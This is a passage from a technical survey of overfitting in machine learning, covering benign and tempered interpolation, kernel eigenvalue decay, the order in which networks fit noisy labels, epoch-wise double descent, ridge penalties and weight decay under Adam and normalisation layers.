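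*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) extends the analysis to fits that minimise other measures of the weights' size. This matters because Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, tends in some settings towards the fit that keeps the largest weight as small as possible, instead of the fit with the smallest sum of squares. The paper covers fits that minimise the sum of |w|^p over all the weights, where p = 2 is the usual case and an infinite p means minimising the largest weight. Fits with any p above 1 can be benign when the weak inputs far outnumber the examples, but the number required rises steeply as p approaches 1. With 1,000 examples, the number of weak inputs must be far more than 1,000 for p = 2, about 32,000 for p = 1.5 and about 3 × 10¹⁶ for p = 1.1.

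At p = 1 the result depends on the distribution of the inputs. With Gaussian inputs the fit can be benign. But Barzilai and Shamir construct a case with two-valued inputs where, with probability at least 1/5, the excess error grows at least as fast as σ² ln n/9. There, the strong input's weight minimises the largest training error instead of the average squared error, so a few extreme labels can determine it. The number of inputs in their example must grow exponentially with n.

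For classification, most theory has covered linear classifiers without a bias term, the constant that practitioners almost always add to the weighted sum. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) shows that the fit can still be benign with one. The bias term acts as an extra input with the same value in every example. This makes the examples less independent of one another, so the proof may require a larger total variance in the inputs. If the inputs all have equal variance, the requirement doesn't change, but it is already severe. Even with well-behaved noise, the number of inputs must grow at least as n³ for the proof to hold, where n is the number of examples, so 1,000 examples need around a billion inputs. These conditions are sufficient, and Kondo notes that the extra variance requirement may come from the method of proof. One sign of this is that the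 requirement becomes stricter as wrong labels become rarer.

### Kernel regression with a fixed number of inputs

In real datasets, the number of inputs per example usually stays fixed as more examples are added. CIFAR-10, for example, has more training images than pixel values per image. But even with few inputs, a kernel method can use infinitely many features, so it can fit noise with features that have little effect on its predictions for new data.

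Kernel regression is linear regression on these features. We can decompose them into uncorrelated patterns over the inputs, called eigen-directions, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ that measures its strength. If the inputs lie evenly on a circle and the similarity depends only on distance, the patterns are waves. For common kernels such as the Laplace and Gaussian, the lowest-frequency waves have the largest eigenvalues.

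Mallinar and colleagues start from a formula that others had derived with methods from statistical physics. For kernel regression without a penalty,

test error ≈ E₀ × (signal not yet learned + σ²)
E₀ = n / (n − L₁² − L₂² − …), with Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

The number Lᵢ is the share of pattern i that the fit recovers, and κ is set so that the shares add up to n. As n grows, κ goes to zero and the model learns all of the signal, so the test error tends to E₀σ². The fit therefore multiplies the noise by E₀.

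Suppose the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank, λᵢ = i^(−a) with a > 1. Then Lᵢ = 1/(1 + κi^a). For large n the sums are close to integrals, and with u = κ^(1/a)·i they become

L₁ + L₂ + … = κ^(−1/a)·I₁, where I₁ = ∫ du/(1 + u^a)
L₁² + L₂² + … = κ^(−1/a)·I₂, where I₂ = ∫ du/(1 + u^a)²

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. Integrating I₁ by parts gives I₁ = a(I₁ − I₂), so I₂ = (1 − 1/a)I₁. The first sum equals n, so the second equals (1 − 1/a)n, and

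E₀ = n / [n − (1 − 1/a)n] = a

The limiting test error is a times the noise variance σ². This includes the noise in the fresh labels, so the excess error is (a − 1)σ². If a is large, the shares drop abruptly from 1 to 0 near i = n. The model is then fitting about n patterns with n examples, much like linear regression at the double descent peak. If a is close to 1, the shares fall gradually, and the model spreads the noise across a long tail of patterns it barely learns.

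*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) relates the harm from fitting noise to the limit of k/r_k as k grows, where r_k is the first effective rank.

| Eigenvalues | r_k for large k | Limit of k/r_k | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i ln² i) | k ln k | 0 | Benign |
| i^(−a) | k/(a − 1) | a − 1 | Tempered |
| 2^(−i) | 2 | Infinite | Catastrophic |

For the power law, the limit exactly equals the excess error in units of σ². In the benign row, k/r_k is 1/ln k, which is still 0.07 at k = 1,000,000. A benign method can therefore need a very large amount of data before it clearly beats a mildly tempered one.

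The Laplace kernel measures similarity as e^(−distance/w), and its eigenvalues fall with a = (d + 1)/d for data in d dimensions. So the limiting error is

(1 + 1/d)σ²

which is 2σ² for d = 1 and 1.1σ² for d = 10. Very wide ReLU networks whose weights barely move have the same rate of decay when their inputs lie on a sphere. These values are approximations, because the formula treats the patterns as independent Gaussian variables. In one dimension, the Laplace fit approaches the joined dots as the data grow, and those have a test error of 5σ²/3, not 2σ². Experiments on spheres confirmed that the excess error falls roughly as 1/d, but Mallinar and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was exactly 1/d or a smaller multiple.

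The Gaussian kernel measures similarity as e^(−distance²/w²) and produces much smoother functions. Its eigenvalues fall roughly as e^(−i^(2/d)), faster than any power, so without a penalty the error diverges as examples are added. In high dimensions the divergence may appear only after a very large number of examples. For d = 1,000, this formula makes the millionth eigenvalue only 3 per cent smaller than the first, and experiments on a sphere of that dimension showed no divergence with up to a million examples. This is probably why the exact Gaussian fit to MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, did so well. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024) has since proved that in fixed dimension power-law decay leads to tempered overfitting and exponential decay to catastrophic overfitting, under assumptions meant to be closer to practice.

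With any fixed positive penalty, both kernels fit benignly, though they no longer interpolate. Adding a constant to each input's similarity with itself, while leaving all other similarities unchanged, makes such a fit interpolate. This adds the constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, just as a penalty does, so the model makes the same predictions at new inputs as the penalised one. It differs only at the training inputs, where it returns the exact labels, so its spikes have zero width.

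Ordinary smooth kernels do not overfit benignly when the input dimension is fixed. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) proves this for every kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs, even if we choose its width after seeing the data. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, show that the cause is the preference for smoothness. They measure roughness by a norm that combines the size of a function with the size of its derivatives. For a range of such norms, any interpolating function whose roughness is within a fixed factor of the minimum has an excess error that does not vanish, however much data there is. Many training points have noisy labels and no close neighbours. A function with limited derivatives cannot return quickly to the true function after passing through such a label,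 so it is wrong over a region about as wide as the gap to the next point.

The lower bound on the harm from fitting noise falls quickly as the interpolating function gets rougher. In three dimensions, with roughness measured by a norm based on squared second derivatives, a function with twice the minimum roughness has a bound 64 times smaller. The bound therefore does not rule out benign fits with sharp spikes, whose roughness can be far above the minimum.

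### Networks trained to interpolation and networks stopped early

In Mallinar and colleagues' 2022 experiments, ordinary networks trained until they fit every training label were tempered. The researchers measured each method's noise profile, a plot of test error on clean labels against the share of training labels that were flipped, at increasing training set sizes. As the training set grows, a benign method's profile falls to zero, while a tempered method's approaches a curve that rises with the share of flipped labels.

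Researchers trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet, an image network with ten times the usual number of filters per layer, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels at every training-set size, even the largest. The same happened with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and with another type of convolutional network on a larger image set. Plots of test error against the share of flipped labels approached straight lines with a slope of about one, so flipping 10 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Copying the label of the nearest training example lowers accuracy by the same amount, and nobody has fully explained why deep networks behave the same way.

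Even very simple problems gave tempered results. In one, the inputs were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the correct label was always 1. After a small share of the labels were flipped to −1, a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units failed to learn to always predict 1, even with 360,000 training examples.

Early stopping made the networks nearly benign. The researchers trained Wide ResNets on the zeros and ones in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and chose when to stop by cross-validation, which scores each epoch on data the network has not trained on. As the training data grew, the test error of the early-stopped networks fell towards zero, even with many flipped labels. When the same networks were trained to interpolation, their test error levelled off at a value that rose with the share of flipped labels. A smaller network that sorted MNIST digits into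 odd and even was close to benign after one epoch and tempered after interpolating.

In one regression test, a network with four hidden layers learned a constant function from labels with noise of variance 1. At first its training and test errors fell together, and the test error came close to the Bayes error of 1. Once the training error fell below 1, the network had to be fitting noise, and the test error rose until it levelled off at a finite value. The networks discussed here were all of moderate size, and the section on early stopping covers whether much larger ones need it.

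### Can a trained network fit noise benignly?

Theoretical work has since shown that it can, but under unusual conditions. Park and colleagues study a ReLU network with one hidden layer, with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of fixed dimension and bounded labels. They change only the initial values of the hidden weights and biases. A small fraction of the hidden units start with ordinary random weights. Each of the others initially responds only to inputs in a tiny circular patch of the sphere, and the patches shrink as the number of training examples grows.

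The patches are so small that each local unit affects at most one training point. The ordinary units learn approximately the same function as kernel regression with a penalty, and the local units fit the remaining errors at the training points. As the data grow, the training error and excess error both vanish, and the network eventually fits every label exactly. With 1,000 points on an ordinary sphere and a failure probability of 0.1, the formula gives patches of radius about 0.00005, while neighbouring points are typically about 0.06 apart. In that case, the local units typically change the prediction on new inputs by no more than 0.003.

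This is the clearest proof so far that gradient descent can produce a spiky fit in a network without high-dimensional data. However, nobody starts networks this way in practice, and the training time in the proof grows roughly as n³, where n is the number of training examples, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. With ordinary methods, the result depends on the number of inputs per example. Karhadkar and colleagues cite work by Kornowski and colleagues on two-layer networks that learn a constant label from data with some labels flipped. Overfitting was benign with at least about n² ln n inputs, or 7 million for 1,000 examples, but only tempered with a single input.

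*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies a deep ReLU network whose weights are drawn at random from all the settings that fit the training data, instead of being found by an optimiser. This procedure would take too much computation to run. The number of inputs is fixed, and a much smaller network can represent the true function. If a share ε of the labels is corrupted and the rest are exact, a network of width W is wrong at a new input with probability at most of order Wε, up to logarithmic factors, provided the data are plentiful and the depth grows with the amount of data. The bound shrinks with the noise, as in tempered overfitting. But it also grows with the width, so for a network 100 units wide it guarantees nothing once about 1 per cent of the labels are wrong.

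The proof starts with the small network that represents the true function and adds units that make a narrow spike at each training point with a corrupted label. The resulting network is still fairly small and fits all the data, so many settings of the larger network must behave like it. The randomly chosen network need not contain spikes.

To tell such fits apart in practice, Nikolaou uses the link, described earlier, between excess error and how much a model's predictions change from one training set to the next. The method trains each candidate on two separate halves of the data and measures how much its predictions on new inputs differ, which requires no labels for those inputs. On 15 real datasets with label noise, the most consistent model fell short of the best candidate by 60 per cent less than the model chosen with a held-out validation set did. The method cannot detect a model that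 is consistently wrong, so it fails when models underfit or when label errors mostly go in one direction.

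## What training fits first, and why noise comes late

Mallinar and colleagues trained a network on noisy labels of a constant function, and it came close to that function before it fitted the noise. Training often goes in this order because gradient descent fits some parts of the labels hundreds of times faster than others. For linear models and very wide networks, a short formula gives how fast each part is fitted.

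### The fitted fraction

As in the earlier argument about wide networks, the errors r on the training examples follow dr/dt = −Kr, where K is the kernel matrix. Along an eigen-direction, K simply multiplies the error by the eigenvalue v, so errors along different directions shrink independently. If u is the error along one direction, then

du/dt = −vu, so u(t) = e^(−vt) × u(0)

Suppose the model starts by predicting zero. Then u(0) is minus the labels' component along that direction, and after time t training has fitted a fraction

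1 − e^(−vt)

of that component. Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so with a learning rate of 0.1, t = 5 takes 50 steps. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, show that cross-entropy leads to nearly the same formula while the predicted probabilities are still close to equal.

The labels' component consists of a true part s and noise with variance σ², and training fits the same fraction of both. Averaged over the noise, the excess error along the direction, measured at the training inputs, is

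s²e^(−2vt) + σ²(1 − e^(−vt))²

The first term is the squared bias, which falls with time. The second is the variance, which rises.

For example, a strong direction might have v = 1 and s = 3, and a weak one v = 0.01 and s = 0.2. The noise variance is 1 in both, so the strong direction is mostly signal and the weak one mostly noise.

| Time t | Strong direction fitted | Weak direction fitted | Total excess error |
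|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9.04 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.9% | 1.03 |
| 50 | 100% | 39.3% | 1.17 |
| 500 | 100% | 99.3% | 1.99 |

At t = 5 the model has fitted nearly all of the signal and very little of the noise in the weak direction. By t = 500 it has fitted that noise as well, and the excess error has almost doubled. A penalty on the weights limits fitting in weak directions according to a similar formula.

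Independent noise has the same variance in every direction, and training fits most of it late because most directions are weak. If 1,000 examples have ten strong directions, 99 per cent of the noise lies in the other 990. This order helps only if the signal is concentrated in the strong directions. If the signal lies in a weak direction, the model fits the noise in the strong directions first.

### Why shared patterns come first

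A direction is strong when many examples share it. Suppose we have 100 photographs of cats. Each photograph's list of slopes (of the prediction with respect to the weights) is the sum of a part common to all the photographs and a part private to that photograph, each with squared length 0.01. The kernel matrix then has 0.02 on the diagonal and 0.01 everywhere else. The direction in which all 100 predictions move together has eigenvalue 100 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 1.01, and the other 99 directions each have eigenvalue 0.01.

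Let the correct label be 1, and suppose annotators labelled 20 of the photographs −1, so the average label is 0.6. By t = 5 the network predicts about 0.62 for the correctly labelled cats and 0.52 for the mislabelled ones, so it still gets every photograph right. The predictions for the mislabelled cats turn negative only at t = 47, and by t = 500 they are close to −1.

A new photograph of a cat has the common part and its own private details. The network predicts about 0.59 for it at t = 5, and further training hardly changes the prediction. Fitting the wrong labels late does no harm here because the network fits them with details that no other photograph has. It would do harm if the new photograph nearly duplicated a mislabelled one, or if the network had to use common patterns to fit the wrong labels.

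### When the formula holds for networks

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that training a very wide network also splits along eigen-directions, each learned at a speed set by its eigenvalue. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the network learns slowly varying patterns first. For shallow, very wide networks, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that the time to learn a wave grows as the square of its frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long.

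These results hold only when K stays nearly constant, as it does in very wide networks. When a network of ordinary size changes its features, a direction that was weak at the start can become strong, so the initial K no longer predicts when the network will fit a noisy label. Cross-entropy loss also causes deviations late in training, because examples that the network already classifies correctly and confidently contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

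### The order of learning in real networks

Evidence from ordinary networks mostly supports the formula's prediction, even though the formula's assumptions fail there. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the high-frequency waves were up to ten times larger. When the researchers randomly perturbed the trained weights, the high frequencies deteriorated before the low ones, which suggests that high frequencies depend on finely tuned combinations of weights.

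They then trained the same network to separate two kinds of MNIST digit and added a wave to the target values. When the wave had a high frequency, the network learned the digits first, so the validation error dipped early and then rose as the network learned the wave. Making this wave larger barely affected the lowest validation error, but a low-frequency wave raised it because the network learned the wave along with the digits. This suggests that systematic labelling mistakes are more harmful than random ones. If annotators label every husky a wolf, for example, the mistake is a shared pattern that a network can learn early.

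*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025), a paper on solving differential equations with networks, notes that the preference for low frequencies appears not only with gradient descent but also with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses estimates of the loss's curvature. But lower frequencies are not always better. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured modern image classifiers and found that changes which improved CIFAR-10 accuracy tended to raise the learned function's frequencies overall, and lowered them only near examples from each class.

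The standard experiment on label noise comes from *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), in which Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced 20 to 80 per cent of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then declined as they fitted the random labels. The researchers measured the complexity of the learned function by the share of validation images whose predicted class changed after an alteration too small for people to notice. This share rose sharply as the networks began to fit the noise.

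They also trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different starting points. With real data, it consistently classified many of the same images correctly across runs and many others incorrectly. When they replaced the images with random pixels, no image was consistently easier than another. This fits the idea that examples are easy when they share patterns with many others.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports when these stages occur in fully connected networks. After five epochs, the networks predicted the correct label for 96 per cent of the mislabelled training examples when 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, and for 83 per cent when 80 per cent were wrong. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. After 200 epochs the networks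 had memorised at least 96 per cent of the wrong labels.

### Test error that falls twice during training

In 2019 Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error can fall early in training, rise as the network starts to fit noise, peak near the time when training error reaches zero, and then fall again. They explained this peak in the same way as the one that appears as models get larger, since a training procedure can also fit more examples the longer it runs.

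Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, argue instead that each part of a model has its own trade-off between bias and variance, and that parts that learn at different speeds reach their best points at different times. The sum of these trade-off curves can have several dips.

The formula for the excess error reproduces this with two directions. Both have a signal with s² = 2, their eigenvalues are again 1 and 0.01, and only the strong direction has noise. The total excess error starts at 4.

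| Noise variance in the strong direction | First minimum | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | none | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.62 | 2.81 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.32 | 5.76 | 4.00 |

The error first falls as the model learns the signal in the strong direction, then rises as it fits the noise in that direction. It falls again when the model learns the signal in the weak direction. With little noise, the error has no peak. With moderate noise, the error is lowest at the end of training, and with a lot of noise, it is lowest at the first minimum.

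Stephenson and Lee analysed a larger model of this kind, with noise only in the stronger directions, and found the same progression. They then trained ResNet18 networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with up to 10 per cent of the labels randomised. In the wider networks, double descent appeared during training once label noise exceeded about 2.5 per cent. At the higher noise levels, the second descent didn't fall below the first minimum.

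Independent noise also enters the weak direction, which gives the error curve one more turning point. With variance 1 in both directions, the error falls to 1.67 at about t = 110 and then rises to 2.

Heckel and Yilmaz removed double descent from two convolutional networks by changing the step sizes of individual layers, and the best error during training improved. Stephenson and Lee also removed it by changing how the network trained, and the final predictions were as good or better. These results are good evidence that learning speeds contribute to double descent, and they count against the idea that a peak must appear whenever training passes the point of fitting all the data.

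Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers on CIFAR-10, with 30 per cent of the labels wrong, and tracked how well they fitted the correct and wrong labels separately. The largest network learned only the correctly labelled images for its first 100 epochs. From then until about epoch 7,000 it fitted the wrong labels and its test loss rose. The test loss then fell for the rest of the 100,000 epochs. The two smaller networks showed no second fall in test loss in a million epochs, although they fitted the wrong labels about as well.

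During training, the networks' average activity for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class became less alike, especially in the deeper layers. In the largest network, one unit in the second hidden layer also grew far more active than the rest at about the time the second descent began. Kubo and colleagues suggest that this unit helps to compress the general patterns into a small part of the network, leaving the rest free to fit the wrong labels, but they did not test this by altering the unit. The separation is not enough on its own to produce a second descent, because the four-layer network separated the two groups about as strongly and did not have one.

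In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) measured how the loss changed around each training image by testing slightly altered versions of it. Small interpolating networks fitted the labels sharply, but large networks, and networks trained for a long time, predicted the wrong label over a wide region around a mislabelled image. One would expect such wide regions from tempered overfitting, whereas the benign fits described earlier have narrow spikes. The second descent in deep networks therefore needs some explanation other than ever narrower spikes.

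### Theories for networks that change their features

Two theories from 2025 describe training when the features are not fixed. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer convolutional network whose inputs each have two patches. One patch is the signal, a fixed vector whose sign gives the true label, and the other is random and different for each example. Some training labels are flipped at random.

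At first, every example contributes about equally to the weight updates. The correctly labelled examples all move the signal's weight in the same direction, and the flipped ones partly cancel this. The group's simulation had 100 examples, a signal of squared length 400, random patches of squared length about 2,000 and a flip rate of 10 per cent. The net contribution to learning the signal is about (90 − 10) × 400 = 32,000, compared with 2,000 for each example's random patch, so the network learns the signal 16 times as fast. At the end of this first stage, it assigns every training example, including the flipped ones, to its true class, and the test error is close to zero.

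The logistic loss then shifts the balance towards the flipped examples. An example's pull is 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the output in favour of its label. If z is 3 for the 90 correctly labelled examples and −3 for the 10 flipped ones, their total pulls are 4.3 and 9.5, so the network now fits the flipped examples through their private patches. Han and colleagues prove that by the time the training loss has converged, the network has fitted a fixed share of the flipped labels and its test error is at least half the flip rate.

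That lower bound depends on unusual test data. Each test input contains a random patch copied from a training example, with fresh noise added, to imitate misleading features that recur in real data. Without such recurrence, fitting private patches would do much less harm, as with the 100 cats. The proof also requires far more numbers per patch than the square of the number of examples. The simulation used 2,000 numbers per patch and 100 examples, well short of that requirement, but still showed both stages. A standard convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and cars with 20 per cent of the labels flipped also showed them. The theory covers only random flips, so it doesn't apply to systematic mistakes like the huskies.

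*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) examines how the delay before a network fits noise depends on network size. The network's output is the average of the outputs of its m hidden units, each multiplied by an output weight. The labels depend on a single hidden direction in the inputs, plus noise. To fit the noise, the output weights must reach a size of about √m, so with 10,000 units they must grow from around 1 to the order of 100.

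When the output weights start small, the network finds the hidden direction in a time that does not depend on m. The training and test errors fall together, in some cases to the Bayes error, and then stay nearly flat for a long time. The output weights become large enough to fit the noise only after a time of order m. The training error then goes to zero while the test error rises, and the hidden units lose their alignment with the hidden direction, a loss Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. If the output weights start at a size of √m, the network largely skips feature learning and predicts worse.

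Larger networks therefore start to overfit later, provided that the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of weights. Most of this analysis uses methods from statistical physics, with a Gaussian approximation to the errors, and simulations of real two-layer networks agree with it. The rigorous guarantee is much weaker, because it ensures a small generalisation gap only for training times well below m^(1/4), where m is the number of units. For a network of 10,000 units, m^(1/4) is 10.

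Both theories predict that fitting the noise eventually harms a shallow network. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) report that deep networks don't always behave this way. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images of 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars, labelling each car "cat" or "dog" at random. In smaller and shallower networks, the test error on new cats and dogs eventually rose as the networks fitted the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every car, and the error hardly rose afterwards. The same happened when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars.

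These networks were still improving on the real task while they memorised, so the two stages can overlap. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová reproduce both kinds of behaviour in a kernel model whose matrix, like that of the 100 cats, has a shared part and a constant added to the diagonal. If the diagonal part is large enough relative to the shared part, the model fits the random labels without the test error ever rising; otherwise, the test error rises late in training. Because the model's features are fixed, it does not explain how a deep network learns suitable ones.

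## Weight penalties, dropout and label smoothing

Gradient descent is slowest to fit the directions in which the data vary least, and most of the noise lies in those directions. A penalty on large weights limits fitting in the same directions, however long training lasts. For linear models, a short calculation gives the best penalty strength and how much it helps. In neural networks, the same penalty often works through a different mechanism, and it rarely stops them from fitting noise.

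### The best penalty for one coefficient

Suppose the label depends on one input x through a true coefficient b, plus noise of variance σ². Let v be the average of x² over the n training examples. This is the strength of the input, equal to the kernel matrix's eigenvalue divided by n. Ridge regression chooses the weight w that minimises

average of (y − wx)² + Lw²

where L sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the slope to zero gives w = (average of xy)/(v + L). Without the penalty, w would be (average of xy)/v, the least-squares weight, so the penalty multiplies the fit by v/(v + L). With many inputs, the same happens along every eigen-direction, each with its own v.

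The least-squares weight averages b over redraws of the noise and has variance σ²/(nv). After the multiplication,

squared bias = b²L²/(v + L)²
variance = v(σ²/n)/(v + L)²

A larger L raises the bias and lowers the variance. Differentiating their sum and cancelling common factors leaves b²L = σ²/n, so

best L = σ²/(nb²)

and the squared error of the coefficient at that point is (σ²/n)/(v + L). The best penalty doesn't depend on v, so one value of L suits strong and weak directions alike if their true coefficients have the same size.

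For b = 1 and σ²/n = 0.1, the best L is 0.1. The table gives the squared error of the coefficient.

| L | Weak direction, v = 0.1 | Strong direction, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.098 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.275 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.827 |

In the weak direction, the error in the least-squares weight is typically as large as the true weight, and the best penalty halves the squared error. In the strong direction, the data already determine the weight well, so the best penalty reduces the squared error only from 0.1 to 0.091. A penalty ten times too strong still helps in the weak direction but nearly triples the error in the strong one. Because b is not known in advance, practitioners choose the L that gives the lowest error on a validation set.

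Bayesian statistics leads to the same formula. Suppose that before seeing the data we believe the coefficient comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and that the noise is normal too. Up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the probability of w given the data is

(sum of (y − wx)²)/(2σ²) + w²/(2τ²)

Multiplying this by 2σ²/n gives the ridge objective with L = σ²/(nτ²). The ridge weight is therefore the most probable weight, and the best penalty corresponds to a prior variance of b². In the example with v = 0.1, the data and the prior provide equal evidence, so the estimate is halfway between zero and the least-squares weight. At v = 1, the data provide ten times as much evidence as the prior, so the estimate is ten elevenths of the way there. The prior's evidence stays fixed as the data grow, so the best L shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

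Ridge regression does limit a linear model's ability to fit random labels. The fitted fraction, v/(v + L), is always below 1, so the model never interpolates, and in weak directions it fits very little. In the earlier example of 100 cat photographs, 20 were labelled −1 by mistake, and the kernel matrix had one eigenvalue of 1.01 and 99 of 0.01. A penalty that adds 0.1 to the diagonal lets the model fit 91 per cent of the shared pattern but only 9 per cent of the differences between photographs. The model predicts about 0.58 for the correctly labelled cats and 0.40 for the mislabelled ones, so it still classifies the mislabelled photographs as cats, however long it trains.

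### Removing the double-descent peak

Linear regression without a penalty has its worst test error when the number of parameters p is close to the number of examples n. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that the best ridge penalty removes this peak. They assume that the inputs are independent normal variables of equal variance, and that the label is a linear function of them plus noise of constant variance. If the squared true weights add up to r², the average squared coefficient is r²/p, and the best penalty is the earlier formula with b² = r²/p. The excess error is then the average over training sets of

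σ²/(nv₁ + pσ²/r²) + … + σ²/(nvₚ + pσ²/r²)

where v₁ to vₚ are the strengths of the p directions in the training inputs. Without the penalty and with at least p examples, each term would be σ²/(nvᵢ), which becomes enormous when some vᵢ is close to zero, as happens when p is close to n. With the penalty, no term can exceed r²/p, so the total never exceeds r², the error of always predicting zero. The proof that more data never hurts takes one further step. A new example can only increase each nvᵢ or leave it unchanged, so every term falls or stays the same.

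For the earlier example with r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the formula gives these excess errors when n and p are large.

| Examples for 100 parameters | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.25 | 4.19 |
| 50 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 91 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 111 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The penalty makes little difference far from the peak but cuts the error to about a fifth near it. Nakkiran and colleagues proved a similar result for model size, using models trained on a random projection of the inputs. Among these models, a larger one is never worse if each size uses its best penalty.

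The assumptions matter because a single penalty applies to all directions, which is a poor compromise if some are clean and others noisy. In the group's counterexample, 98 per cent of examples activate only a clean input, and the other 2 per cent activate only an input whose label is pure noise of size 20. Even with the best penalty for each sample size, going from one training example to two slightly raises the expected error, from below 8.157 to above 8.179. For normally distributed inputs of unequal variance, the researchers conjectured that more data never raises the expected error with the best penalty. They checked this numerically but did not prove it.

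They also trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with no added label noise. With no weight penalty, or one that was too weak, test error showed double descent. With the best penalty for each width, test error mostly fell as the networks grew. The best penalty varied with width, so one copied from another model may not remove the peak in test error.

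### Weight decay with adaptive optimisers

In a neural network the penalty acts through the gradient. The slope of (λ/2)w² is λw, so a step of gradient descent becomes

new w = (1 − ηλ)w − η × slope of the loss

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same small fraction at each step. With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to penalising the squares of the weights. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that the two differ under Adam, and that common software libraries offered only the squared penalty, often under the name of weight decay.

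Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient as well. Suppose two weights equal 1, their typical gradients are 10 and 0.1, the learning rate is 0.001 and λ is 0.01. The penalty moves the weight with large gradients towards zero by 0.001 × 0.01/10 = 10⁻⁶ per step. It moves the other weight by 10⁻⁴, a hundred times as much. Loshchilov and Hutter's variant, AdamW, applies the shrinkage outside the division, so both weights shrink by 10⁻⁵. No single λ makes the two methods agree, because each weight would need a different λ.

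On CIFAR-10 and a small-image version of ImageNet, AdamW had a test error about 15 per cent lower, in relative terms, than Adam with the squared penalty. The advantage held for training runs of 100 to 1,800 epochs and for three learning-rate schedules. AdamW was also easier to tune, because its best λ is nearly independent of the learning rate, whereas with a squared penalty the best λ changes whenever the learning rate does. The best decay was weaker for longer training runs. Developers of language models now use AdamW routinely, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ.

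### Why decay acts differently with normalisation layers

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts the batch average from a unit's weighted sum and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling all the weights going into that unit doubles both the sum and its standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that a penalty on such weights cannot make the function simpler, because the network can shrink the weights without changing any prediction.

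The size of the weights still affects training. Halving the weights doubles the slope of the loss, and since the weights are now half as long, a step of the same learning rate turns their direction four times as far. The effective learning rate is therefore

η / ‖w‖²

Without decay, random gradients keep lengthening the weights, and the effective learning rate falls towards zero. Weight decay counteracts this growth, so the weights settle at a length proportional to the fourth root of η/λ, which makes the effective learning rate proportional to √(ηλ). Van Laarhoven tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network of four convolutional layers and found that test error was roughly constant across combinations of η and λ with the same effective learning rate. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every step, λ had almost no effect unless it was very large.

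*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) attributes nearly all of the benefit of weight decay in networks with batch normalisation to its effect on the effective learning rate. Without decay, the effective learning rate fell by a factor of ten over the first 50 epochs. A higher learning rate increases the effect of random variation between batches, which seems to lead training towards weights that predict better.

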